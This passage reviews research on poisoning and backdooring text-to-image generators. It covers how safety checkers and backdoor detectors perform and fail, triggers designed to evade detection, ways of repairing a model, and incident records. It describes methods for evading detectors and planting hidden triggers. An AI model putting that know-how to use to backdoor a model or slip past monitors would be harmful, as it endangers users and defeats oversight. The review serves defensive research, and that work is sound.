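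|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 30.6% | 16.6% | 306 | 165,834 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4V | 14.4% | 42.5% | 144 | 424,575 | 0.2% |
| Multi-headed classifier | 55.8% | At most 0.5% | 558 | At most 4,995 | At least 8% |

The false-alarm rates for Q16 and GPT-4V are higher than they would be in ordinary use. UnsafeBench collected its pictures by searching for unsafe themes, so even the harmless ones often resembled hateful content. The rate for the multi-headed classifier comes from the everyday captions in the 2023 audit, and is an upper limit because some of the flagged pictures were unsafe. The classifier's miss rate assumes that every picture in the meme test was hateful. Because the rates come from different sets of pictures, the rows cannot be used to rank the checkers.

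The tests show that an operator has to trade false alarms against missed hateful pictures. No service could block a sixth of its harmless pictures, so an operator would raise the threshold and let more hateful ones through. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, more than nine in ten of the blocked pictures that reviewers searched for signs of poisoning could be harmless. Grouping the blocked pictures by prompt could help, because a poisoned phrase would produce many alarms for the same words, but only if the checker catches a sizeable share of the pictures.

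### Checks during generation

In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose screening each picture before it is finished. A small classifier checks the denoising network's estimate of the noise at an early step and stops generation if the estimate looks like the start of an unsafe picture. This saves the computing time that a service would otherwise spend finishing pictures it then blocks.

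The researchers trained the classifier on noise estimates from Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 1,400 prompts from the I2P benchmark and 1,400 everyday captions. It was right 91.0% of the time in tests with undisguised unsafe prompts and 93.9% in tests with prompts that attackers had disguised, an average of 92.5%. The best of seven prompt filters averaged 65.0%. That comparison exaggerates the difference for at least one filter, OpenAI's moderation service, which was right only 61.8% of the time but had an AUC of 91.0%. A different threshold would have made it much more accurate.

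The labels are another weakness, because Yang and colleagues counted every I2P prompt as unsafe, although most of the pictures in the original I2P study passed the image classifiers. The I2P prompts and the everyday captions also tend to call for different styles of picture, so the classifier may have learned partly to distinguish the styles as well as safe content from unsafe.

The approach could suit a poisoned model, because the noise estimates depend on the picture the network is about to draw. If a cat prompt leads to nudity, the estimates should start to resemble those for nudity. But poisoning also changes the network that makes the estimates, so a classifier trained on the original network's estimates may be less accurate. Early checks could also be less reliable if only some of the training pictures for a word are poisoned, because the first estimates may not yet show which kind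 of picture will emerge. The experiment used ordinary Stable Diffusion, so these points are inferences from how diffusion works.

### NudeNet as a measuring tool

Researchers also use checkers to score their experiments, so a checker's mistakes can end up in the published results. They often use NudeNet to detect nudity. The version they use to evaluate erasure marks body parts and gives a confidence score for each.

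In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that NudeNet often flagged pictures with no explicit nudity. They had erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then attacked the model with prompts designed to bring nudity back. The attack succeeded in 36 of 118 cases according to NudeNet, but in none according to a stricter test. The false alarms included blurred or censored bodies, men's chests, clothed people, armour and puppets.

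The stricter test uses LlavaGuard's answers to two questions, one about visible anatomy and one about the whole composition. A picture counts as explicit only if both answers are a clear "yes" and either the first is especially clear or NudeNet's confidence score is high. On 83 labelled pictures, this rule caught 15 of the 19 explicit ones and wrongly flagged none of the other 64. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same 83 pictures, so the rule may do worse on new ones.

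They scored several erased models both ways. In the table, TINA+ is an attack that tries to recover the erased content without using any words. Each cell gives the share of cases that NudeNet counted as nudity, followed by the share under the stricter test:

| Model | Ordinary prompts for nudity | TINA+ attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1%, 35.6% | 100.0%, 42.4% |
| ESD | 21.2%, 2.5% | 86.4%, 39.0% |
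| UCE | 24.6%, 0.0% | 97.5%, 41.5% |
| MACE | 10.2%, 0.0% | 93.2%, 43.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.5%, 0.0% | 92.4%, 44.9% |
| VisualErase | 1.7%, 0.0% | 19.5%, 0.0% |

The choice of judge changes how the erasure methods rank as well as their scores. With ordinary prompts, ESD looks slightly better than UCE under NudeNet and slightly worse under the stricter test. Under both judges, however, TINA+ recovers nudity from the four older erased models about as often as from the original, which supports the view that these erasure methods block access to content without removing it.

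NudeNet's mistakes explain only part of the difference between the judges. The stricter test doesn't count underwear, men's chests or anything too blurred to recognise, and it missed about a fifth of the explicit pictures in its own calibration. Its designers also had an interest in the result, because the test lowers their own method's TINA+ rate from 19.5% to zero. But that method has by far the lowest TINA+ rate in the table with either judge.

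For published attack scores, the effect depends on whether researchers report a difference or a ratio. If the true share of explicit pictures is $r$, the detector catches a share $s$ of them and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the measured rate is

$$R = r\,s + (1-r)\,f$$

Suppose a backdoor raises the true rate from 1% to 10%, with $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 5%. The measured rate rises from 5.9% to 13.5%, so a tenfold increase looks like little more than a doubling. The difference between the two rates is less distorted, but $f$ may vary between models. Erased models sometimes draw blurred or censored-looking bodies, which NudeNet can wrongly flag, so its counts can make an erasure look weaker than it is. Small changes in counts of exposed body parts are therefore weak evidence unless someone has checked the pictures. Some of the changes that Braun and colleagues report for backdoors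 planted before erasure are this small.

Tools that check for other content make similar mistakes. In a test of erasing a celebrity's face, a face classifier counted eight pictures as successful recoveries, but Xiang and colleagues did not recognise the person in any of them.

Repeating the scoring with a second judge can reduce the risk. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) did this when it compared multimodal language models with diffusion models as image generators. A moderation service and the multi-headed classifier both rated the multimodal models as more likely to produce unsafe pictures. Their agreement supports the ranking but would not reveal content that both miss.

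### Tests on poisoned generators

Most of the error rates above come from collections of pictures, not from poisoned generators. The clearest direct test is the BadVideo experiment, in which GPT-4o missed nearly half of the poisoned clips even when it saw every frame. That attack spread its content over time, so the result is a poor guide to how well checkers catch poisoned still pictures.

Some attack experiments provide indirect evidence that checkers work. Briglia and colleagues, for example, used InstructBLIP to count the nude pictures from their backdoored version of FLUX. A service that ran InstructBLIP with the same question would have blocked every picture they counted, and very few of the pictures made without the trigger. This reasoning is partly circular, because unsafe pictures that InstructBLIP missed were not counted. It still suggests that an attacker gains little by poisoning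 a model to produce obvious nudity if the service runs a competent checker.

For hateful memes, the evidence is inferred from tests on the memes themselves. Wu and colleagues recommend that services compare each generated picture with a set of known hateful memes, train a classifier on them, and update both the set and the classifier as new memes appear. They also suggest collecting users' complaints. They do not say how many of their own poisoned pictures these measures would catch.

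An attacker might also try to train a generator to make pictures that a particular checker misjudges. Qu and colleagues showed that tiny, calculated pixel changes could make all five conventional classifiers misjudge almost every picture they had previously judged correctly. PerspectiveVision still judged about nine in ten correctly under the same kind of change. The researchers altered each finished picture individually, but someone who poisons a model has no access to the finished picture. The generator itself would have to produce the right changes, which is harder and which the benchmark did not test.

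A safety checker can block pictures only if somebody runs it. Qu and colleagues removed Stable Diffusion's filter for their audit, and anyone who has the weights can do the same. A checker therefore can't stop someone who has the weights and wants the hidden content, such as the buyer of a secret key for an adapter. Users of a hosted service can't remove its checker. In September 2026, Xiang and colleagues asked a commercial image service to replace a celebrity's face with that of an unknown person. The service rejected the finished picture. After they reworded the request, it rejected the prompt.

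Unsuspecting users who run a model at home benefit from leaving the checker on, but false alarms give them a reason to turn it off. Someone who uploads a poisoned model along with its software can also leave out or weaken the checker, so users are safer getting the checker from a source they already trust.

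## Tests of backdoor detectors

A backdoor detector looks for signs of tampering instead of unsafe content, so in principle it could catch a hateful symbol that every safety checker misses. Most published detectors examine one prompt at a time to decide whether it activates hidden behaviour, which suits a service that screens prompts as they arrive. A platform that hosts other people's models needs to know whether someone has tampered with a model, preferably before anybody types the trigger. The owner of a tampered model also wants to remove the hidden behaviour. A method that does well at one of these tasks may be of little use for the others.

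### Signals inside the model

The detector in *T2IShield* (2024) reads the cross-attention maps. Normally, the maps for different objects cover different parts of the picture. When a trigger takes over the picture, the maps of the other words come to resemble the trigger's, which the paper calls the "Assimilation Phenomenon". One version of the test, FTT, measures how much the maps differ. In simplified form, it calculates

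$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert M_i - \bar{M}\rVert_F$$

where $M_i$ is the map of word $i$, $\bar{M}$ is the average map, and the norm is the square root of the summed squared differences. If $F$ is unusually low, the maps are too alike and the detector flags the prompt. The other version, CDA, compares how the maps vary together, which can reveal subtler changes. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) instead follows changes in attention from one denoising step to the next.

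According to a summary in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), NaviT2I masks one word of the prompt at a time and records how much the network's activations change in the early steps. It then adjusts for how much the masking changes the prompt's meaning, since removing "cat" should have a much larger effect than removing an odd character. A word that changes the activations far more than its meaning explains is a likely trigger.

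Li, Li and colleagues' own detector, SET, deliberately disturbs the model. It multiplies the attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

$$R^{\lambda} = \text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V, \qquad D(\lambda) = \text{MSE}(R^{\lambda}, R^{1})$$

A factor above 1 concentrates attention on the best-matching words, and a factor below 1 spreads it more evenly. $D$ measures how far the layer's output moves from normal. The paper illustrates the idea with a prompt of two words, which have scores $a$ and $b$, attention weights $p_1$ and $p_2$, and single-number values $v_1$ and $v_2$:

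$$\frac{dR^{\lambda}}{d\lambda}\bigg|_{\lambda=1} = p_1p_2\,(a-b)(v_1-v_2)$$

A backdoor therefore changes the response if it changes how the words compete or what they contribute. SET records $D$ at five strengths, in several layers and over the first five denoising steps. A small network learns the range of normal responses from 1,000 clean prompts, and SET flags any prompt whose response falls too far outside it.

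The paper proves that clean and triggered prompts are distinguishable near $\lambda = 1$ if their average sensitivities differ. It assumes this difference without deriving it. SET uses factors from 0.2 to 20, which extend far from 1, so the support for the method comes mainly from experiments.

A method published in September 2026 also learns from clean prompts only. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, call it NDDL. At each step it condenses the attention weights, the latent and the estimated noise into a list of numbers $r_t$. A network trained on clean generations predicts the next list, $\hat{r}_{t+1}$, and the error is

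$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\lVert r_{t+1} - \hat{r}_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the length of the list. NDDL averages the error over short windows of steps and keeps the highest average, so that a brief disturbance doesn't disappear in an average over the whole process. It sets the alarm threshold from the mean and spread of the scores on clean prompts. In a test on BadT2I, attention alone gave 63.5% accuracy, while all three kinds of information together gave 99%.

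### Signals in the pictures

Users of a hosted service cannot see attention maps or activations. UFID needs only the pictures. It makes several variants of a prompt, generates a picture from each and scores how alike the results are, in essence as an average over all pairs:

$$A = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{sim}(I_i, I_j)$$

where $I_1$ to $I_N$ are the pictures. Variants of a clean prompt should produce varied pictures, whereas a trigger that survives the changes may keep producing the same one. This works best if the hidden target is one fixed picture. A backdoor that only turns dogs into cats leaves the rest of the scene free to vary, so its pictures may be as diverse as clean ones.

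*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the picture with the prompt. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture several times, and the method keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists. It treats objects as suspicious if the prompt requests them but the picture lacks them, or if they appear in the picture without being requested.

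Ordinary generators also add trees and leave out umbrellas, so the method then checks whether the mismatch persists. It removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates more pictures and asks the vision-language model whether each suspicious object is present. For an unrequested object $o$, the score is

$$s(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}^{(i)}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}^{(i)}}+e^{\ell_{\text{no}}^{(i)}}}$$

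where $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for answering "yes" and "no" about picture $i$. For a missing object, the method averages the probability of absence. Without this second stage, BlackMirror wrongly flagged 93.06% of clean prompts. With it, the rate fell to 15.09%. Separate branches of the method look for inserted patches and changes of style.

### Access, cost and accuracy

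The first four rows of the table come from Li, Xu and colleagues' tests on eight combinations of attack and target, all using Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last two rows come from SET's and NDDL's developers, who reported accuracy but not separate false-alarm rates.

| Detector | Access needed | Work for each prompt | Attacks tested | Triggered prompts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
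| T2IShield | Attention maps | Reads the maps from a normal generation | Eight settings | 43.2% | 45.3% |
| NaviT2I | Activations | Repeats early steps with words masked | Eight settings | 84.8% | 9.3% |
| UFID | Pictures only | Makes several pictures and compares every pair | Eight settings | 79.6% | 48.8% |
| BlackMirror | Pictures only | Makes about five more pictures and questions a vision-language model | Eight settings | 95.4% | 15.1% |
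| SET | Attention layers | Repeats the first five steps at five strengths | Five attacks | 84.8% accuracy | Not reported |
| NDDL | Attention, latents and noise | Follows one generation with a small network; running time not reported | Five attacks | 96.8% to 99.0% accuracy | Not reported |

BlackMirror's average false-alarm rate combines widely varying results, including 0% in one setting and 28.12% in another. Many of the percentages are consistent with samples of only about 25 to 30 clean prompts. With samples that small, a measured rate of zero would be compatible with a true rate of 10%. According to the paper's text, false-alarm rates for object swaps are below 5%, but two of the four in its results are 10.34% and 14.29%.

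NDDL's developers also tested a poisoned adapter and a newer model. They used the version of MasqLoRA that swaps one object for another, not the adapters with hidden nudity or violence. STEDF is a detector from the earlier paper *STEDiff*. The figures are accuracies on equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, so guessing would score 50%:

| Detector | MasqLoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | MasqLoRA on SDXL | Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
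|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 68.1% | 65.8% | 42.2% |
| T2IShield | 81.3% | 86.8% | Not reported |
| NaviT2I | 91.3% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| STEDF | 97.5% | 96.3% | Not reported |
| NDDL | 98.2% | 98.1% | 91.2% |

These good results for MasqLoRA show that an adapter can leave traces much like those of a poisoned checkpoint. The Stable Diffusion 3.5 result covers only one attack. NDDL's accuracy was similar on PixArt-α, another diffusion transformer, at 92.3%. Both accuracies are several points below NDDL's results on the older designs.

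When a test uses equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, the detector's accuracy sets an upper limit on its false-alarm rate. An accuracy of 98.2% means that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 3.6%, so the false-alarm rate is between 0% and 3.6%. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the upper limit is 17.6%.

### The same attack in four studies

Four studies tested some of the same detectors on the EvilEdit backdoor and got very different results. The table again gives accuracy on an equal mixture of prompts. The figures for Li, Xu and colleagues are calculated from their catch and false-alarm rates. Where T2IShield has two figures, they are for FTT and CDA.

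| Study | T2IShield | NaviT2I | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Li and colleagues (SET) | 42.4%, 49.7% | 61.2% | 51.8% |
| Li, Liu and colleagues (NDDL) | 85.3% | 94.8% | 62.5% |
| Li, Xu and colleagues (BlackMirror) | 34.8% | 72.0% | 64.4% |
| Chen, Jiang and colleagues (SemBD) | 55.5%, 54.0% | 54.3% | 45.5% |

NaviT2I performed very well in one study and barely better than guessing in another. The studies used different prompts and, in one case, a different version of Stable Diffusion, and they may have set their thresholds differently. The teams also had different interests, since three were promoting a new detector, while Chen, Jiang and colleagues were promoting an attack meant to evade detection. Without an independent benchmark that fixes the prompts, targets and thresholds in advance, no single accuracy figure reliably shows how well a detector will perform in use.

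SET is also sensitive to the number of clean prompts used to train it. Its average AUC over five attacks was 95.1% with 1,000 prompts, but 37.8% with 600, 61.8% with 800, 44.5% with 1,200 and 70.1% with 1,500. Guessing would achieve an AUC of 50%. Li, Li and colleagues describe 1,000 as the best balance, but a defender with no examples of the attack would be unable to discover that.

A detector can rank prompts well but set its threshold badly. On IBA, an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger, SET had an AUC of 92.9% but an accuracy of 64.9%. Triggered prompts usually scored higher than clean ones, but many still fell on the wrong side of the boundary SET had learned from clean prompts.

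### One triggered prompt in 10,000

Laboratory tests usually contain as many triggered prompts as clean ones. In real use, triggers would be rare. If a share $\pi$ of prompts contains a trigger, and a detector catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and one in 10,000 contains a trigger, so that 100 prompts are triggered and 999,900 are clean. The first row below uses invented rates for a very good detector, and the other rows use published rates. For NaviT2I, the false-alarm rate is the share of prompts it flagged on an untampered model in Chen, Jiang and colleagues' tests. VillanDiffusion is an attack that returns one fixed picture.

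| Detector | Caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| BlackMirror, average | 95.42% | 15.09% | 95 | 150,885 | 0.06% |
| NaviT2I on VillanDiffusion | 99.00% | 9.76% | 99 | 97,590 | 0.10% |
| NaviT2I on SemBD | 12.00% | 9.76% | 12 | 97,590 | 0.01% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than 99% of alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be true, the rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one clean prompt in 10,500. The published tests are too small to show whether a detector achieves this rate. Li, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 clean prompts for each attack. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its actual false-alarm rate could be about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false alarms a day.

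A service could send flagged prompts to a second detector. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean prompts and their mistakes were independent, only about 100 false alarms would remain each day, along with about 90 true alarms. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because both detectors could flag the same unusual but innocent prompt. A service could also run each flagged prompt on a trusted copy of the model, if it has one, and compare the pictures.

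### From a suspicious prompt to a suspicious model

A platform might judge a whole model by running a prompt detector on many ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including it at least once. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector would also raise about 100 false alarms for that one true alarm.

Defenders can use trigger inversion to search for an unknown trigger, optimising inputs until hidden behaviour appears instead of waiting for a prompt that sets it off. Two well-known methods, Elijah and TERD, deal with backdoors whose trigger is a fixed pattern added to the starting noise. Li, Xu and colleagues discuss both as defences for generators that take no prompt.

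To make such a backdoor work, the attacker has to train the network to carry the added pattern through the denoising steps. The network's output therefore shifts in a predictable way when the pattern is present. In outline, Elijah searches for a pattern $\delta$ that produces this shift:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \Big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\delta,\,T)\big] - \lambda\delta\, \Big\rVert$$

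where $\epsilon$ is random noise, $T$ the first denoising step and $\lambda$ a constant. The search begins with a random, non-zero pattern, because $\delta = 0$ can fit the formula without revealing anything. It calculates how each number in the pattern affects the error, adjusts them all slightly and repeats. TERD also reconstructs a pattern, refines it in a second stage and measures how far noise containing the pattern differs from normal noise. A large difference suggests that the model has a backdoor.

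This search suits noise because the pattern is a grid of numbers. A small change to one number usually causes a small change in the output, so the search can find which direction improves the result. Words can't be changed gradually, because there is nothing halfway between two entries in CLIP's vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 49,000 entries, which allow roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ sequences of five. A defender can optimise the vectors that stand for words, but the best vector may not correspond to any text that a person could type.

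The defender also doesn't know the target. Finding an input that leads to nudity is weak evidence of a backdoor, because a clean model may produce nudity from many ordinary descriptions. The defender has to find an input that looks harmless but still leads to nudity, and "looks harmless" is hard to express as a formula. Li, Li and colleagues name the large trigger space as a major difficulty for methods that examine whole models.

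The closest text version in the studies covered so far is PoisonLoRA's slow prompt search on its own adapters, which did not recover the exact trigger. Erasure methods such as RECE and Receler also search for vectors, but their search is easier because the target concept is given.

Finding the trigger is much easier once somebody has typed it. NDDL takes a flagged prompt $p$ and replaces each word in turn with several function words, such as "the" or "of". The score for word $i$ is

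$$C_i = S(p) - \text{median}_{v}\,S\big(p^{(i \to v)}\big)$$

where $S$ is the anomaly score and $p^{(i \to v)}$ the prompt with word $i$ replaced by $v$. If the anomaly falls sharply, the word is probably part of the trigger. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method identified every part of the trigger in 98.8% of prompts with one-word triggers and 89.2% of those with sentence triggers. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it did so in 87.5% of prompts.

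### Triggers designed to avoid detection

Several detectors assume that one word behaves oddly. SemBD violates this assumption, because its trigger is a meaning that many different sentences can express. Chen, Jiang and colleagues compared the share of triggered prompts that each detector caught with the share of prompts it flagged on an untampered model:

| Detector | Flagged on the untampered model | SemBD prompts caught |
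|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 9.76% | 12.00% |
| UFID | 18.65% | 20.05% |
| T2IShield (FTT) | 11.41% | 25.80% |
| T2IShield (CDA) | 5.39% | 2.00% |

Only FTT flagged triggered prompts much more often than prompts on the clean model, and it still missed about three quarters of the triggered ones. Detection depends on the hidden target as well as the trigger. SemBD's targets contain several related things, which spreads attention across the prompt. With a single-subject target, FTT caught 100% of triggered prompts and CDA caught 98%. T2IShield may therefore be more useful against a backdoor that produces one hateful figure than against one that produces a complicated violent scene, but the experiment did not test such pictures.

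*Trigger without Trace* (2025) introduced IBA, an attack that leaves few signs of this kind. It evaded CDA, which had an AUC of 5.5% in tests by Li, Li and colleagues. This is far below 50%, meaning that CDA almost always scored triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones. A defender who knew this could reverse the test, but the reversed test would fail against Rickrolling, where CDA's AUC was 99.9%.

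IBA is stealthy, but in Chen, Jiang and colleagues' comparison it worked in only 66.2% of attempts and raised FID from 24.49 to 48.70. A buyer might therefore notice the poor pictures even if the detector missed the backdoor. SemBD did not have this drawback.

Both attacks are designed to evade older detectors. SET did better than those detectors on IBA, but this doesn't show how well it would do against an attacker who has studied SET. Li, Li and colleagues mention adaptive settings in their introduction but report no results for them, and Li, Liu and colleagues report no such test for NDDL. An attacker with a copy of a detector could add its score to the training objective and try to keep it low. This may be harder with SET and NDDL because they combine many measurements, but only an experiment could show how much harder.

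### Poisoned words without a trigger

None of the detector tests in this section included trigger-free poisoning, such as the experiment that attached a hateful meme to "a photo of a cat". Such prompts may contain no odd word for a detector to find. "Cat" should dominate the attention maps of a cat prompt, and masking it should change the activations a great deal, so T2IShield and NaviT2I may not flag either sign as abnormal.

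SET and NDDL have a further problem because they learn what is normal from the suspect model itself. If the clean-looking training prompts include the poisoned word, the detectors may treat its effects as normal. Leaving the word out would help, but the defender would have to know which word is poisoned.

BlackMirror is the most promising of these methods for this case, since it could detect that the cat is missing and that an unrequested figure keeps appearing. But it relies on a vision-language model to recognise what has gone wrong, and that model might still classify a cat with the features of a meme as a cat. UFID might detect that the pictures are too alike, but only if its changes to the prompt leave the poisoned word in place.

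### Repairing a model

Some defences try to stop a backdoor from activating rather than detect it. One makes small changes to the characters and words of every prompt to try to break the trigger. According to *Trigger without Trace*, this is very effective at preventing activation but greatly reduces the quality of ordinary pictures. This defence also leaves the backdoor in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the defence is still exposed.

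Removing a backdoor requires changing the model. A defender who knows the trigger can use an edit like UCE's to redirect it to a harmless meaning. In earlier tests on BadT2I, fine-tuning on normal pictures with the trigger in their captions also worked quickly. T2IShield includes a similar repair stage after detection and localisation. Such repairs remove the known link but may leave other triggers working. A repair for a semantic trigger would also have to cover its paraphrases.

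Without knowledge of the trigger, the usual options are clean fine-tuning and pruning, which removes part of the network. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tried both on SemBD. Its success rate stayed above 90% throughout fine-tuning on harmless pictures, whether they adjusted all the weights or trained a LoRA adapter. Pruning did work eventually:

| Share pruned | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
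| None | 100% | 23.83 |
| 30% | 97% | 27.26 |
| 40% | 63% | 29.52 |
| 50% | 0% | 47.53 |
| 70% | 0% | 35.46 |

Every setting that eliminated the backdoor also raised FID to at least 35.46, so the repaired model produced noticeably worse images. A developer would probably want to fine-tune it to recover the lost quality, but the researchers did not test whether this would bring back the backdoor.

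No one seems to have published a test of whether a repaired generator responds to its trigger again after fine-tuning on harmless data. Such a test is worth running because, in the erasure experiments, harmless fine-tuning brought back much of what ESD had removed. UCE's edits were more stable in several of those experiments, so repairs that use a similar edit might last longer.

Owners with a clean copy of the same model can avoid these uncertainties by using that copy instead. A poisoned adapter is the simplest case, because unloading it restores the base weights exactly. If someone has merged the adapter into a checkpoint, then to subtract it the owner would need the original adapter file and the strength at which it was added.

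## Incident records and the motives of possible attackers

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case in which someone poisoned an image generator and ordinary users then received sexual, violent or hateful pictures. Keyword web searches for poisoned models, and for records of them in three collections of AI incidents, found none. The searches did not go through any collection entry by entry, left out the notices that sharing platforms issue, and did not systematically cover news from 2025 and 2026, so a confirmed case could still exist.

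Some lists include cases that sound like attacks of this kind but are not. A memo on data poisoning by INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, includes attacks on Wikipedia and LAION in 2023 among its real-world case studies. This probably refers to a feasibility study from that year, in which researchers poisoned neither. Wu and colleagues describe a real-world incident in which, they say, somebody altered a language model to state a false fact and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The model, which produced text rather than pictures, appears to be PoisonGPT, a security company's demonstration.

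### Why a missing record is weak evidence

Few people have a chance to notice a poisoned generator. Sharing platforms check preview pictures and descriptions but not weights, and a backdoor that needs a secret key may never produce an unsafe picture for anyone who would complain.

Public collections also miss cases that somebody did notice. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely heavily on published reports, so an adapter that a platform quietly deletes may never appear in them. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs several security databases, has a scheme in which trusted contributors share anonymised data about AI incidents (MITRE, 2024). A company can report an attack there without the public learning of it. MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, is small. When it added a case study from the security company Trend Micro, it had accepted only 31 since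 2020, according to the company.

An incident record may not show what caused the output. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1165* covers a nude video of a singer that Grok Imagine made without an explicit request, and it names no attacker. A news report in the same database offers two explanations, neither involving an attack, for the sexualised pictures made by the photo app Lensa: an apparently missing safety filter, and sexual pictures of Asian women that recur in the training data. Deliberate poisoning could produce pictures that look much the same to a user.

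How much the silence proves depends on how likely each attack is to become public. If that chance is $d$ for each of $n$ independent attacks, the chance that none of them leaves a record is

$$P(\text{no record}) = (1-d)^n$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $d$ is 5%. Ten attacks would leave no record 60% of the time, but a hundred would leave none only 0.6% of the time. The absence of cases is therefore better evidence against frequent attacks than against occasional ones. It is also better evidence against crude attacks, which many users would see, than against hidden functions.

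### NullBulge and malicious files

The best-documented hostile act against users of image generators involved malicious software. In early 2024 a Californian, Ryan Kramer, posted a program on GitHub and other sites, presented as a tool for making AI art. A file in the program gave him access to the computers of people who downloaded it, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*. He used the login details of one of them, a Disney employee, to take about 1.1 terabytes of the company's internal messages. At least two other people downloaded the file.

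Kramer then contacted the employee, claiming to be a member of NullBulge, a supposed group of Russian activists, and threatened to leak the data. When he got no reply, he published the data, along with the employee's medical and bank records. Hoodline's *Santa Clarita Man Sentenced For Disney Slack Hack* (2026) reports a prison sentence of one year and three months.

NullBulge claimed to be defending artists. 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* quotes its view that AI art harms the creative industry and "should be discouraged". SentinelOne's *NullBulge*, a security company's analysis from before the plea agreement, treats NullBulge as a real group, though prosecutors later called it fake. The analysis doubts the group's stated motive because the same persona had sold stolen login data and stolen access keys for OpenAI's services.

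The case shows that people will install image-generation software from a stranger, and that an attacker can use this trust to do serious harm. It is not evidence that the attacker wanted to change what a generator draws. Someone who can run code on a victim's computer can steal passwords and private files, which are worth more to most criminals than a disturbing picture. The AI Incident Database accordingly files the case under malware.

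CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of software supply-chain attacks, describes two malicious model files that researchers found on Hugging Face in February 2025. The files contained code that connected the user's computer to an outside address, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of learning about them. The case shows that hostile uploads reach model-sharing sites, although here the danger came from the code rather than the model weights.

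### What it would cost to poison a web dataset

An attacker with little money could afford to plant pictures on the web, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of web addresses that supplied 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. To check whether people still downloaded from such addresses, the researchers acquired a few for each of ten datasets and served no pictures from them. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

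They also looked for attackers who had already poisoned the datasets. For Conceptual Captions, they compared the original pictures with what the addresses now returned, and found only one address with a new owner and changed pictures, which was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand of the 4.2 million sites with altered pictures, including the 700 with the most alterations, and none looked malicious. This is the most direct search for real poisoning in the literature discussed here, but it could not detect someone who had owned a website all along or had posted poisoned pictures before LAION collected its links.

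The attacker in this study can replace 41,000 pictures but cannot edit their captions, and so cannot choose how many of them carry a particular word. If the captions were a random sample, and "dog" appeared in 0.1% of them, as in the LAION subset that Shan and colleagues counted, about 41 of the attacker's pictures would carry the word, against some 400,000 clean ones. Shan and colleagues needed poison equal to about 2% of the related clean data. Sixty dollars would be far too little to poison "dog" in this way, although it might be enough for a rare word if enough of the captions happened to contain it.

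The researchers demonstrated a different kind of sabotage more convincingly. They replaced 1,000 pictures in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-type model on it. This model caused Stable Diffusion's safety filter to treat a chosen picture as unsafe, with a success rate above 90%. An attacker could use this method to make a service block harmless pictures, but not to make the generator produce unsafe ones.

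Since the first version of the study, six of the datasets have added cryptographic hashes of their pictures, and the most popular download tool has added an option to check them. LAION has also withdrawn LAION-400M. However, three large datasets released after the study first appeared still had no hashes when the researchers updated it in 2024. Of the 2.9 million Conceptual Captions pictures still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their originals exactly, so a developer who required matching hashes would have discarded more than 60% of the available pictures, nearly all of them harmless.

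For most of the attackers considered below, an adapter is more practical. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker with consumer hardware and no access to anyone's training data. The attacker can also test the adapter before releasing it.

### The objection from uncensored models

Low cost alone is not a reason to poison an image generator, and people who want explicit pictures can already make them with models that have no safeguards. OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022) records this use of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, the month of its public release. OECD's *xAI's Grok Imagine Sparks Controversy with Adult Content Generation Feature* (2025) records that Grok Imagine, a commercial product, later offered sexual content as an official feature through its "spicy" setting.

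Poisoning seems unnecessary for producing explicit pictures, given the scale of direct misuse. According to the AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), Grok produced about 3 million sexualised pictures of people without their consent in 12 days, before xAI restricted it. The entry attributes these pictures to use of the product, not to tampering.

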